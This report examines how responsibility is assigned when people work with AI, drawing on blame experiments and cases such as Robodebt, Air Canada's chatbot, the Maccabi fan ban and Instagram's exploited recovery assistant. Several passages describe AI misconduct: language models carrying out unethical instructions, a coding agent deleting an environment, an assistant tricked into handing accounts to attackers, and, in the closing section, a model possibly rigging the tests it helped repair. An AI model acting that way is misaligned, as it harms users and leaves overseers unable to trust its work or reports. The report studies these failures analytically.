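| 4 | | Somebody else | 64 | 55 |

In every version, the human got more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, by 7 to about 14 points. In the first study, people with an AI partner still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, but this was less than a human partner got.

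Answers also varied much more when one member was an AI. When both were human, most people chose something near an even split. In the second study's serious-harm version, the standard deviation was 23 points with an AI partner and 11 with a human one. A company's staff could therefore disagree about who is responsible for an AI's mistake, even if their average answer moves towards the human.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as less autonomous, or less free to choose what it does. In the second study, participants rated the human as more autonomous when the partner was an AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect on responsibility. But they rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgement they had already made. The results gave less support to two other explanations.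 People with an AI partner didn't feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and although they thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, this didn't account for their judgements.

An even split is not clearly the correct answer, although Nyilasy and colleagues regard it as correct because the story gave no reason to blame either member. A bank employee has a duty to treat applicants lawfully and can lose her job if she doesn't, and neither applies to an AI system. Someone who gives her 65 points may be making a sensible judgement about accountability without claiming that she caused 65% of the harm. Participants saw only the word "responsible" and had to decide for themselves what it meant.

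The effect looks fairly dependable because it appeared in all four studies. However, the studies weren't preregistered, and all of them used imagined scenarios about bank loans, so no participant faced a real customer or risked a real reprimand.

### Do the results conflict?

The fourth AIHR study directly compared how people judge themselves and others. Having an AI partner raised the responsibility participants assigned to themselves by about 10 points and to an employee called Jo by about 9, which is no meaningful difference. Participants did assign themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than Jo, but because the AI partner had a similar effect in both cases, a tendency to excuse oneself and blame others does not reconcile the two papers.

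The choice of comparison explains more of the apparent conflict between the two papers. In their main result, Wiles and colleagues compare an AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI partner with a human one. Both papers would be right if a manager blamed herself most for work done with a tool, somewhat less for an AI employee's work, and least for a human employee's work.

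In firms without AI agents on a chart, managers who read about ALEX-3 took about 4 points more accountability for its work than managers who read about Alex, the human employee, took for Alex's. Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, though this one could easily be due to chance. In firms with AI agents on a chart, managers took about 6 points less accountability for ALEX-3's work than for Alex's. The papers therefore disagree only about this small subgroup, and may not disagree at all if its result does not hold up.

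The studies also differed in when they asked about responsibility and who could be held responsible. Participants in the bank scenarios knew that harm had occurred and that an investigation had blamed their team. They could assign responsibility only to one of the team's two members, not to the bank's executives or the software supplier. The HR and finance managers had just finished reviewing documents, had no harm to explain, and could choose among several parties.

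AI may weaken a person's sense of responsibility while she checks its output, and increase the responsibility that others assign to her after something goes wrong. She would then have the least reason to be careful when care could still help. This is a guess, because no study has followed the same people from checking the output to being blamed for an error.

### When following the system is the safer choice

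An employer can move responsibility to a tool through what it expects people to do with the tool's recommendations. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of AI at work, found that these expectations differ between organisations. In healthcare, clinicians kept the final decision, and overriding the system was an ordinary part of their job. In some management work, the organisation expected people to follow the system's output and required them to justify any departure from it.

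Such a rule changes which mistakes are costly to the worker. Imagine that an AI system recommends supplier A and the analyst, having read both companies' accounts, prefers supplier B. If she follows the system and A fails, her manager will mostly blame the system, and she loses £100. If she overrules it and B fails, she has to explain herself and loses £500. Let q be the probability, in her judgement, that the system is wrong, and assume that one of the two suppliers will fail. Following the recommendation costs her £100 × q on average, while overruling it costs £500 × (1 − q). She gains from overruling only if

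q > 500 / (500 + 100) = 83%

When q is 70%, she expects to lose £70 by following the system and £150 by overruling it, so she approves a recommendation she thinks is probably wrong. Her employer loses the same amount whichever supplier fails, so it would want her to overrule the system whenever q was above 50%.

More checking wouldn't help the analyst, because she has already checked and reached the right conclusion. The employer would have to make the consequences of either mistake equally serious for her, for example by asking for a justification whether she follows the system or overrides it. Requiring a justification only when she overrides it can be defended if the system is better than the people who use it. But then the employer has decided that staff should usually follow the system, and it is unfair to describe the result as the analyst's free choice.

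### Cheating through a machine

People can also use a machine to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with tasks in which participants could earn more by cheating. The research comprised 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in total, according to *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (Disabled World, 2025), a reprint of an announcement by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

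In the basic task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others told a machine how to report them by giving it explicit rules, choosing the examples it learned from, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. About 95% of people who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with 12% to 16% of those who set a general goal.

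The form of the instruction affects how plainly a person has to admit what she wants. Someone who writes a rule turning every three into a six has to spell out the lie, but someone who sets a goal can move a setting towards profit and leave the machine to work out the rest. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that requests for cheating rose when people could get a machine to cheat without telling it what to do, whether they had chosen to delegate or had to.

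Moral distance may not be the only reason participants cheated more when they could choose a vague instruction. Offering "profit" as an alternative to accuracy also suggests that the experimenters regard profit as an acceptable answer. And a participant who sets the control halfway has a less definite intention than one who types in a false number. The size of the difference therefore depends partly on the design of the control. The stakes were also small and no victim was present, so a company shouldn't expect 84% of its staff to cheat when they get an AI agent.

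The experiments on written instructions to large language models are closer to current office work. People didn't always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents to. The larger difference, according to Köbis and colleagues, was that machines were far more likely than humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced such compliance but usually didn't end it.

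Human employees sometimes refuse, and a manager who expects a refusal may not make the request. If an AI agent simply complies, the organisation loses that check. A sales director might tell an agent to "get the quarterly figures to target" and never ask how it did so. If an auditor later finds invented orders, the director can say, and may even believe, that he didn't request them.

### Hiding a decision behind a tool

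The sales director's defence is an example of what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call agency laundering, which hides who made a decision much as money laundering hides where money came from. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019) describes how a person can obscure her own responsibility by having a technology take some action and letting the technology stop others from demanding an account from her.

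Rubel and colleagues argue that someone with power over an outcome can avoid answering for it by giving a tool a part in the decision. She presents the tool as having qualities that would justify the outcome, such as neutrality or reliability. People affected by the decision then direct their questions to the tool and overlook her part in it. She wrongs the people who are owed an explanation by failing to answer to them, in addition to any harm the decision does. Rubel and colleagues apply the idea to several real systems, including software that scores schoolteachers and software that manages Uber drivers.

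In an invented example, a purchasing director wants to drop the company's small suppliers because they are troublesome to deal with. He buys a scoring tool, sets it to weight company size heavily, and tells the suppliers he rejects that an objective system ranked them. Every number the tool produced may be correct, but he chose the weight, and the suppliers cannot know that there was a choice to dispute. The hiring manager in tianpan.co's example got the same kind of cover from a screening tool he knew to be biased.

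Organisations have good reasons to hand decisions to a procedure. A fixed score can stop a director from favouring his friends, but only if he gives up some of his discretion. If the tool is neutral and reliable, he hides nothing by saying so. People could therefore accuse an organisation of laundering responsibility through almost any rule they dislike.

The two cases differ in how the director responds when a rejected supplier asks why size counted for so much. If he explains the weight, defends it and changes it when the supplier shows that it is wrong, he has used a procedure and remained accountable for it. He is laundering his decision if his only answer is that the system decided. This test works less well for sincere people. The managers in the ALEX-3 experiment had only read a description of the AI employee and hadn't invented it to protect themselves. If anyone launders responsibility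 in a real firm of that kind, it is more likely the executives who put the agent on the organisation chart, and they may only have wanted to encourage people to use it.

### Blaming the person nearest the error

Agency laundering protects the people who chose a tool. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a worker with little control who takes the blame instead, as the safety driver would if held solely responsible for the Uber crash in Tempe. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

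One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Operator error became a leading explanation of the accident, although the panel's designers had given the operators a light that didn't show whether the valve was actually closed.

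An AI agent's log could lead an investigator to make the same mistake. It might show that a developer allowed the command that deleted a customer database, but not that she had already answered 60 harmless permission prompts that afternoon.

The bank experiments give Elish some support, because participants moved responsibility towards the human when they knew nothing about who had controlled what. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that this could lead to scapegoating. But blame in a moral crumple zone is misplaced by definition, and the scenarios had no correct division of responsibility against which to judge participants' answers.

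The crumple zone concept has a real weakness. Calling somebody a crumple zone assumes an answer to how much control she had, which is usually the question in dispute. Operators are sometimes negligent. The analyst could have found the wrong revenue figure in two minutes with a document that was open on her desk, so it would be odd to call her a victim of the system if her manager criticised her. Her position would be different if she had 200 summaries to approve in a day. The metaphor gives investigators a good reason to ask what the person could see, how much time she had and whether she could have stopped the process, but they have to establish the answers themselves.

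### Too many contributors

Sometimes no one person is clearly to blame, even though nobody is hiding anything. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Outsiders who look for a single decision-maker find several people who each played a small part.

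Nyilasy and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary case that shows how AI increases the number of parties involved in a decision. A bank's lending team, made up of an employee and an AI model, has been rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The loan officer says that she followed the workflow. The supplier says that its model only made recommendations. The compliance unit can't find any single action that caused the harm. All three statements may be true, so if the bank blames the supplier, the supplier can blame the bank in turn. If a bank buys a model because the supplier has tested it, and the supplier relies on the bank to review each decision, perhaps nobody has tested the model and the review together.

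Involving several people can also weaken checking beforehand, even if they care only about the organisation. Suppose 5% of documents contain an error that would cost a company £5,000, and a check costs £15 and finds 80% of errors. If nobody else checks, one person's check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £5,000 = £200. If two colleagues have already made independent checks of the same quality, only 4% of the errors are left, and a third check is worth £8, less than it costs. A reviewer who believes that the other two have checked is therefore right to skip her own check. If all three believe this about one another, nobody checks, and the company loses a check worth £200.

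The extra reviews that the managers in the ALEX-3 experiment asked for may add little if the second reviewer assumes that a senior manager has already read the document carefully, because she may then sign it without checking it properly herself. A second reviewer helps a great deal if she knows that the first did a poor job.

Thompson didn't think that many hands excuse everyone. The usual reply is that responsible people may exist even when they are hard to find, and that individuals remain answerable for what they knowingly did or carelessly left undone. In the lending case, somebody decided to use the model without testing it on different groups of applicants. Somebody else wrote a workflow that gave the loan officer no reason to question the model. These are ordinary failures, and an investigator with access to the records could probably identify the people responsible.

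Responsibility also doesn't have to be divided into shares. If two guards both leave a gate open, each can be fully to blame for the theft that follows. The two sets of experiments didn't allow for this, because participants had to make the points add up to 100, so a manager who wanted to hold the AI's supplier more accountable had to hold somebody else less accountable. Part of what looks like responsibility moving from one party to another may come from how researchers asked the question. The analyst can be fully responsible for comparing the figure with the annual report, and her manager can be fully responsible for asking whether she did.

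In a 2026 Wharton School survey, more than 1,000 business leaders were split over whether the employee, the manager or the risk team is responsible for AI. Choosing the manager or the risk team moves responsibility upward from the person who used the tool. Choosing the employee keeps it with the person who can most easily check the tool's output, but could make her a crumple zone if she had no time to check or no power to refuse.

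A split among company leaders over who is responsible is harmless if each company has made its own choice and its staff know what it is. Two banks can assign the same duty to different people and both be well run. The split is a serious problem if an analyst, her manager and the risk team inside one company would each say that one of the others is responsible. A survey of leaders across many companies can't distinguish between these situations.

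## Organisations that deferred to a system

An inquiry can sometimes show whether people in an organisation each thought someone else was responsible, because investigators read the letters and minutes and question the people who wrote them. Official inquiries have examined an Australian welfare scheme and a British police force's advice about a football match, and a Canadian tribunal has ruled on an airline's chatbot. A consultancy's faulty report to the Australian government led to official letters and repeated corrections. There is much less public evidence about the 2026 failures at Amazon and Instagram, and it comes mostly from company statements and press reports.

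### Debts that the government didn't have to prove

Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments in Australia, used a simple calculation and no generative AI. According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The scheme covered cases going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging.

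Averaging spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in a fortnight. She has no income while claiming, so she is entitled to the full amount. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce each payment by A$400. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$5,200, although she reported everything correctly. The method works for people with steady pay, but people who move on and off benefits often have irregular work.

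Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that a welfare recipient's legal entitlement depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The department could have checked this, because it had the power to request or compel payslips and bank statements. Instead, the Robodebt scheme could generate a debt automatically, and the recipient then had to disprove it, often with records several years old. This shifted the checking to people who had no control over the calculation and might no longer have the documents.

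This arrangement could also make errors look like savings. If the woman in the example couldn't find her old payslips, she would pay A$5,200 and the department would record the payment as a recovered debt.

Wilkie (2023), an Australian member of parliament, says he warned the public, the Ombudsman and ministers about the scheme in 2016, after hearing from distressed constituents. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of that year, but the government kept it running until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's overview of the inquiry. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, as The New Daily (2023) reports.

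Officials therefore had reasons to doubt the debts for about three years. Some of them may have trusted the calculation, but automation bias can't explain why others carried on after hearing the objections. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, in her preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and says there seems to have been little interest in whether the scheme was legal. She was also struck by how far public servants went to oblige ministers, which suggests that pressure from above mattered more than trust in the computer.

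According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,300 each. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely by averaging. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and victims settled with the government for A$1.2 billion in 2020.

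In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", a verdict that the prime minister, Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. One of the commission's recommendations, listed in a briefing by his department, PM&C, is that the benefits agency should design its processes around the people it serves. This is sensible but too general to have stopped Robodebt by itself. The law already had a more specific safeguard, a requirement to use actual earnings, and the scheme went ahead without meeting it.

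### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto after a death in the family. The chatbot's answer was that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the flight, according to Hong and Foster in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund six days later. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

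Air Canada could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with the policy page on the same website. Moffatt could have caught it too, because the answer linked to that page, so accepting the answer was over-reliance by the definition used here. But the tribunal found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably. According to a summary by Mondaq, it saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. Checking that a company's statements agree with each other is the company's work, not the customer's.

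An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, according to Business Law Today. But when Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline denied liability.

According to the passage from the ruling quoted by Low (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal described this as "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own actions. Many accounts, including the one in Business Law Today, say the airline itself argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The airline's actual argument was broader. Taken literally, it would also have excused Air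 Canada from answering for what its human staff told customers.

The tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to shift responsibility away from itself and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on, causing them to lose money. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages.

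The ruling clearly makes Air Canada responsible to the customer, but it has limited legal weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The ruling also gives companies little financial reason to check their chatbots' answers. If 100 customers had received the same wrong answer and only one had gone to a tribunal, the damages would have come to about C$6.50 per wrong answer. The ruling also doesn't establish whose job it was at Air Canada to test the chatbot.

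### A review with invented references

In Australia, an outside review meant to check an automated system contained errors. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to assess whether the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework was working as intended. The framework governs penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations.

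Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, contained made-up quotations from a federal court judge and references to reports that don't exist. The errors came out in late August, when the Australian Financial Review published the findings of a researcher, Christopher Rudge (Fortune, 2025). A revised version removed the false material and disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. Deloitte also agreed to refund part of its fee.

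Looking up a reference usually takes a few minutes. Deloitte's writers and reviewers could have checked the references before delivering the report, and the department could have checked a sample before publishing it. The public corrections don't explain why nobody caught the errors. Reviewers at Deloitte may have assumed that the writers had checked the references, and the department may have assumed that a large consultancy would have done so. This is a guess, but it would match the earlier example of the analyst and her manager.

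It isn't certain that AI produced the false references. Deloitte confirmed that it had used a set of tools based on GPT-4o but hadn't confirmed whether these caused the mistakes, according to Accounting Times. Language models are known for producing plausible references to works that don't exist, so AI is the most likely explanation. The department had licensed the tools and hosted them on its own systems, which could have given Deloitte an excuse to shift responsibility, but the department still held the firm to account. In a letter to Deloitte titled *Targeted Compliance Framework*, it wrote that it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" and that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the work.

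Its public statements were milder. A spokesperson said the review's substance and recommendations were unchanged, and Deloitte said the same. They may be right, since a sound analysis of computer code doesn't depend on a quotation from a judge. But a reader who has found invented sources in a report has less reason to trust the parts that are harder to check.

In a notice, DEWR (2025) described the first correction as a small number of changes to references and footnotes, but the department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The Department of Finance, which oversees the government's agreement with consultancies, separately wrote to Deloitte for more information. These steps dealt with one firm's report and didn't settle who should check references in future reports.

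### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv learned that they couldn't attend their team's match at Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. The Home Secretary later told parliament that Birmingham City Council had made the decision on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, which had acted on a recommendation by West Midlands Police (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

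The police had supported their recommendation with false claims, some of which came from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. The best-known claim described a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never happened. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, and *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter by the chief inspector of police forces, explain how this came to light. The chief constable at the time was Craig Guildford.

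| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | A police commander sends the advisory group a letter with inaccurate claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group decides to exclude Maccabi fans |
| 24 October | The group meets again and considers a police report that includes the fictitious match |
| 1 December | Guildford tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
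| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs "We do not use AI" and says an officer had used Google |
| 12 January | Guildford writes to MPs that the match came from Copilot |
| 14 January | Cooke reports that another member of the force had told inspectors about Copilot |

The match that an AI invented first appeared in a report written after the decision to ban the fans, so it could not have caused the ban. Other AI-generated claims had reached the advisory group earlier, in the letter of 10 October. Cooke found that the police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their briefing on 16 October, but thought the commanders who recommended the ban would have had them in mind. The committee concluded that the force's assessment of the Amsterdam disorder, including what it understood from a call with Dutch police, tipped the force towards a ban. AI probably played a modest part in the decision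 and a larger one in the attempt to justify it.

The justification still mattered because the chair of the advisory group had promised a completely fresh review on 24 October and had asked for information robust enough to rely on.

The officer who found the West Ham match had first checked a reliable source. At the hearing on 6 January, recorded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford explained that the officer had searched the national football intelligence system and found nothing relevant. The national lead for football policing confirmed that the system held no record of incidents involving Maccabi in Britain. Paul Kohler, an MP, asked why the officer hadn't stopped there. It was a good question, because the lack of any record was evidence about how risky the fans were. Guildford still believed that the officer had then used Google rather than Copilot, but in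 either case the mistake was to take a match from an unreliable source without confirming that it had been played.

Several other people could have stopped the error. Cooke found that some of the material in the report of 24 October hadn't gone through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The most senior level of the force nevertheless approved it. The advisory group could also have questioned the report, but Cooke thought the police had made their case so emphatically that the group's members had little choice. The committee, however, wrote that the group should have examined the evidence critically, since what happened in Amsterdam was public knowledge.

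Both inquiries blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. This explains how an invented match could go unnoticed, but also mistakes that may have had nothing to do with AI. The police wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, a figure that Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. The police also claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch, somebody apparently from a pro-Palestinian group had thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal. The committee traced some key claims about Amsterdam to Copilot but didn't publish a full list, so it is unclear which of the errors were human.

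The denials repeated the original failure. Guildford passed on what others had told him about the search, when he could have asked to see it, just as his force had passed on the match. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara told the same hearing that "AI was not used", and the force told The JC, a newspaper, that somebody had done a simple internet search without AI. According to The National (2026), Guildford said he had believed the Google explanation until the Friday before his correction. The committee accepted that he hadn't intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". MPs had asked him about AI five weeks before the second hearing, and people in the force knew about Copilot by the time he appeared.

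Responsibility for the ban also shifted between organisations. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, wrote in November that accountability lay with the advisory group and that this was not a police decision. The council did have the formal power, but the committee found that police input had been the main influence on the decision. According to evidence the committee saw, the use of Copilot was unauthorised. The person who typed the query bears some responsibility, as do the senior officers who approved a report that had skipped the normal checks.

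The police watchdog, the IOPC, is investigating people at several levels of the force. In August 2026 it reported an indication that Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It is still investigating, so this is not a finding against them. Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct* (2026) reports that three serving officers and a staff member had received notice that they were under investigation.

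The force suspended officers' use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March 2026, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). The Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026) records the government's promise to explore stronger guidance for advisory groups. Better guidance seems more useful than the suspension, because even without Copilot an officer can find a false claim on an ordinary website and a commander can send it out without asking the intelligence unit.

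### Amazon's outages

Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours in March 2026. The same month, its retail business held a meeting about a series of outages. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for the meeting, which Orosz (2026) quotes at length in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* The newspaper had earlier reported on an incident at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business, that involved Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro. Amazon's account differs from the reporting on how far AI was to blame.

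| | Amazon's account | What the Financial Times reported | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS interruption, December 2025 | An "extremely limited" event caused by user error | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated an environment, interrupting a service for 13 hours | Four unnamed people |
| Retail outages up to March 2026 | An erroneous "software code deployment" caused the six-hour outage, and the review was "part of normal business" | AI-assisted changes were one of several factors in a "trend of incidents" | An internal briefing note and an email |

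Amazon's description of the AWS incident comes from PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* and the software vendor Tessl's blog, which quotes Amazon as saying that the incident was "user error, not AI error". The account of the retail outage comes from *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of the newspaper's report.

The two accounts of the AWS incident could both be true. If an engineer gave an agent permission to delete an environment and didn't watch what it did, the engineer made the mistake, even though the agent carried out the deletion. A senior employee, also unnamed, told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. Orosz blames whoever failed to set limits for the agent. He compares the agent to a text editor, which nobody holds responsible when a programmer deletes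 the wrong lines.

The comparison is only partly fair, because a text editor doesn't choose which lines to delete. Orosz himself notes that engineers are still learning how these agents behave, and that Amazon strongly encourages their use. Blaming "user error" could therefore make an engineer a moral crumple zone if the company had made wide permissions normal, but it would be fair if she had ignored a clear rule. The public accounts don't show which happened.

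The briefing note on the retail outages is an internal document, so it is better evidence than an anonymous recollection. It lists "novel GenAI usage" without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor, but it doesn't show that AI-written code caused the six-hour outage. Later accounts don't make this distinction. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes two outages of about six hours each in March and says that public reporting pointed to AI-assisted code shipped without proper checks. A "software code deployment" could have involved AI, but Amazon didn't say in its statement that it did.

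Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The rule fits poorly with Amazon's claim that AI was only incidental to the AWS incident, although it came from a different part of the company and may have been a precaution. It also shifts responsibility to senior engineers, who may have less time for it. PC Gamer points out that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025. AWS says it added safeguards after its own incident, including mandatory peer review.

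### Instagram's account recovery tool

No worker approved a bad answer in the Instagram failure. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, switched on an AI support assistant for every Facebook and Instagram account, according to Techlicious. Users couldn't opt out. Meta claimed in its announcement, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), that its AI could prevent account takeovers by detecting combinations of changes that would look harmless to a human reviewer.

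By the end of May, attackers were using the assistant to take over accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions spread on Telegram and that intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the top enlisted member of the US Space Force. An attacker would start a password reset for somebody else's account and then ask the assistant to link a new email address to it. In some cases the assistant reportedly sent a verification code to the attacker's address, according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. Entering the code proved that the attacker controlled the new address, but not that they owned the account.

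Meta said the recovery system hadn't properly verified whether the address receiving the reset link matched the one on the account, according to ThaiCERT's *Instagram Users Urged to Enable 2FA After Vulnerability Found* (2026). Ordinary software can make this check every time without any judgement. Meta could have tested for the flaw before release by trying to recover an account with the wrong address. Account holders could protect themselves by turning on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but they couldn't fix the recovery system.

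Meta told the attorney general of the US state of Maine that 20,225 accounts were compromised between 17 April and 31 May, according to Quinlan in *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do*. The company disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links and put the affected accounts through a security check. A spokesman said the issue was resolved, but Quinlan cites a report that attacks continued into June, after Meta announced a fix.

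The case is good evidence about the risks of giving an AI tool power over accounts without a working safeguard. The press sometimes covers it alongside stories about AI-written code, but it isn't evidence about the quality of such code, because Meta didn't say in its explanation whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty recovery system, or whether anyone reviewed it. The main facts come from Meta's own disclosures and from attacks that outsiders could see, so, unlike those in the AWS story, they don't depend on unnamed staff.

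### Individual lapses and leaders' decisions

If a more careful person in the same job could have prevented the harm, individual over-reliance is at least part of the explanation. Otherwise, the people who designed the process matter more.

| Case | Could a careful individual have caught it? | What leaders did about checks |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Staff could object, but each debt came from the method itself | Made recipients disprove debts and continued despite warnings |
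| Air Canada | Yes, the customer, though the tribunal didn't expect it | Failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy |
| Deloitte | Yes, by looking up the references | Unknown |
| West Midlands Police | Yes, by looking up the match | Approved a report that had bypassed intelligence checks |
| AWS | Probably, by limiting or watching the agent | Encouraged AI use; who set the permissions is unknown |
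| Amazon's retail outages | Unknown | Had not fully established safeguards for new uses of AI |
| Instagram | Not the account holder | Released a tool without a working check; whether anyone knew is unknown |

West Midlands Police is the clearest case of over-reliance by individuals. An officer accepted a false output that a quick search of past fixtures would have exposed, and several colleagues then accepted it from the officer. The case also shows poor management, because the force had an intelligence unit to catch such errors and commanders sent out a report without using it properly. Leaders failed to insist on the check, though nothing in either inquiry suggests they had decided to abolish it.

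Robodebt is the clearest case of a decision by leaders. A clerk who compared every debt letter with the calculation would have found that they matched. To find or fix the error, she would have had to obtain payslips that the scheme didn't require, or persuade her superiors to abandon the method. Training staff to be more sceptical of computers would have helped little unless somebody with authority had listened to them.

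The Air Canada and Instagram cases are closer to Robodebt than to the police case, since in both the company released a tool to the public without making sure that it worked. But the Australian government had years of warnings, whereas there is no evidence that Air Canada knew about the wrong answer before Moffatt complained, or that Meta knew of a flaw when it released its tool. It is therefore safer to describe both companies as careless.

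The evidence doesn't show which of the two explanations is right for Deloitte or Amazon. A Deloitte consultant may have skipped a check that the firm required, or the firm may have left no time for it in the budget. The false references would look the same in either case. At AWS, an engineer may have ignored the limits on Kiro or may have worked with permissions that somebody else had set. Deloitte's timesheets and Amazon's permission records could probably show what happened, but neither is public.

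All of these cases are failures that became known, so they can't show how often organisations defer to a system without harm. They do show that the people who notice tend to be outside the organisation. Welfare recipients complained about Robodebt, a customer challenged Air Canada, and an outside researcher found Deloitte's references. The Sunday Times questioned West Midlands Police's claims about Amsterdam after asking the Dutch police about them. The force could have done the same before it sent the report.

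## AI companies relying on their own models and on outsiders

Staff at an AI company often have no independent source against which to check the AI tool they rely on, because it is also the product they have to assess. A police officer who doubts Copilot's claim about a match can look it up in a fixture list that Copilot had no part in making. Students in Skitka's simulated cockpit could likewise compare the automated aid with gauges that were always accurate. At an AI company, the model may have repaired the tools that staff use to check it.

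### Using a model to repair its own tests

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model "extensively" to debug the software that runs and scores its own tests. Staff were working under time pressure and also used the model to analyse results and fix problems.

Anthropic itself raised the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures its abilities. It didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of this kind, and it had found no evidence of them.

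That lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model helped run the assessment. But the argument is only partly circular, since Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings, watched how it behaved in pilot use and brought in some outside testers. A model rigging its tests would have had to get past all of these checks.

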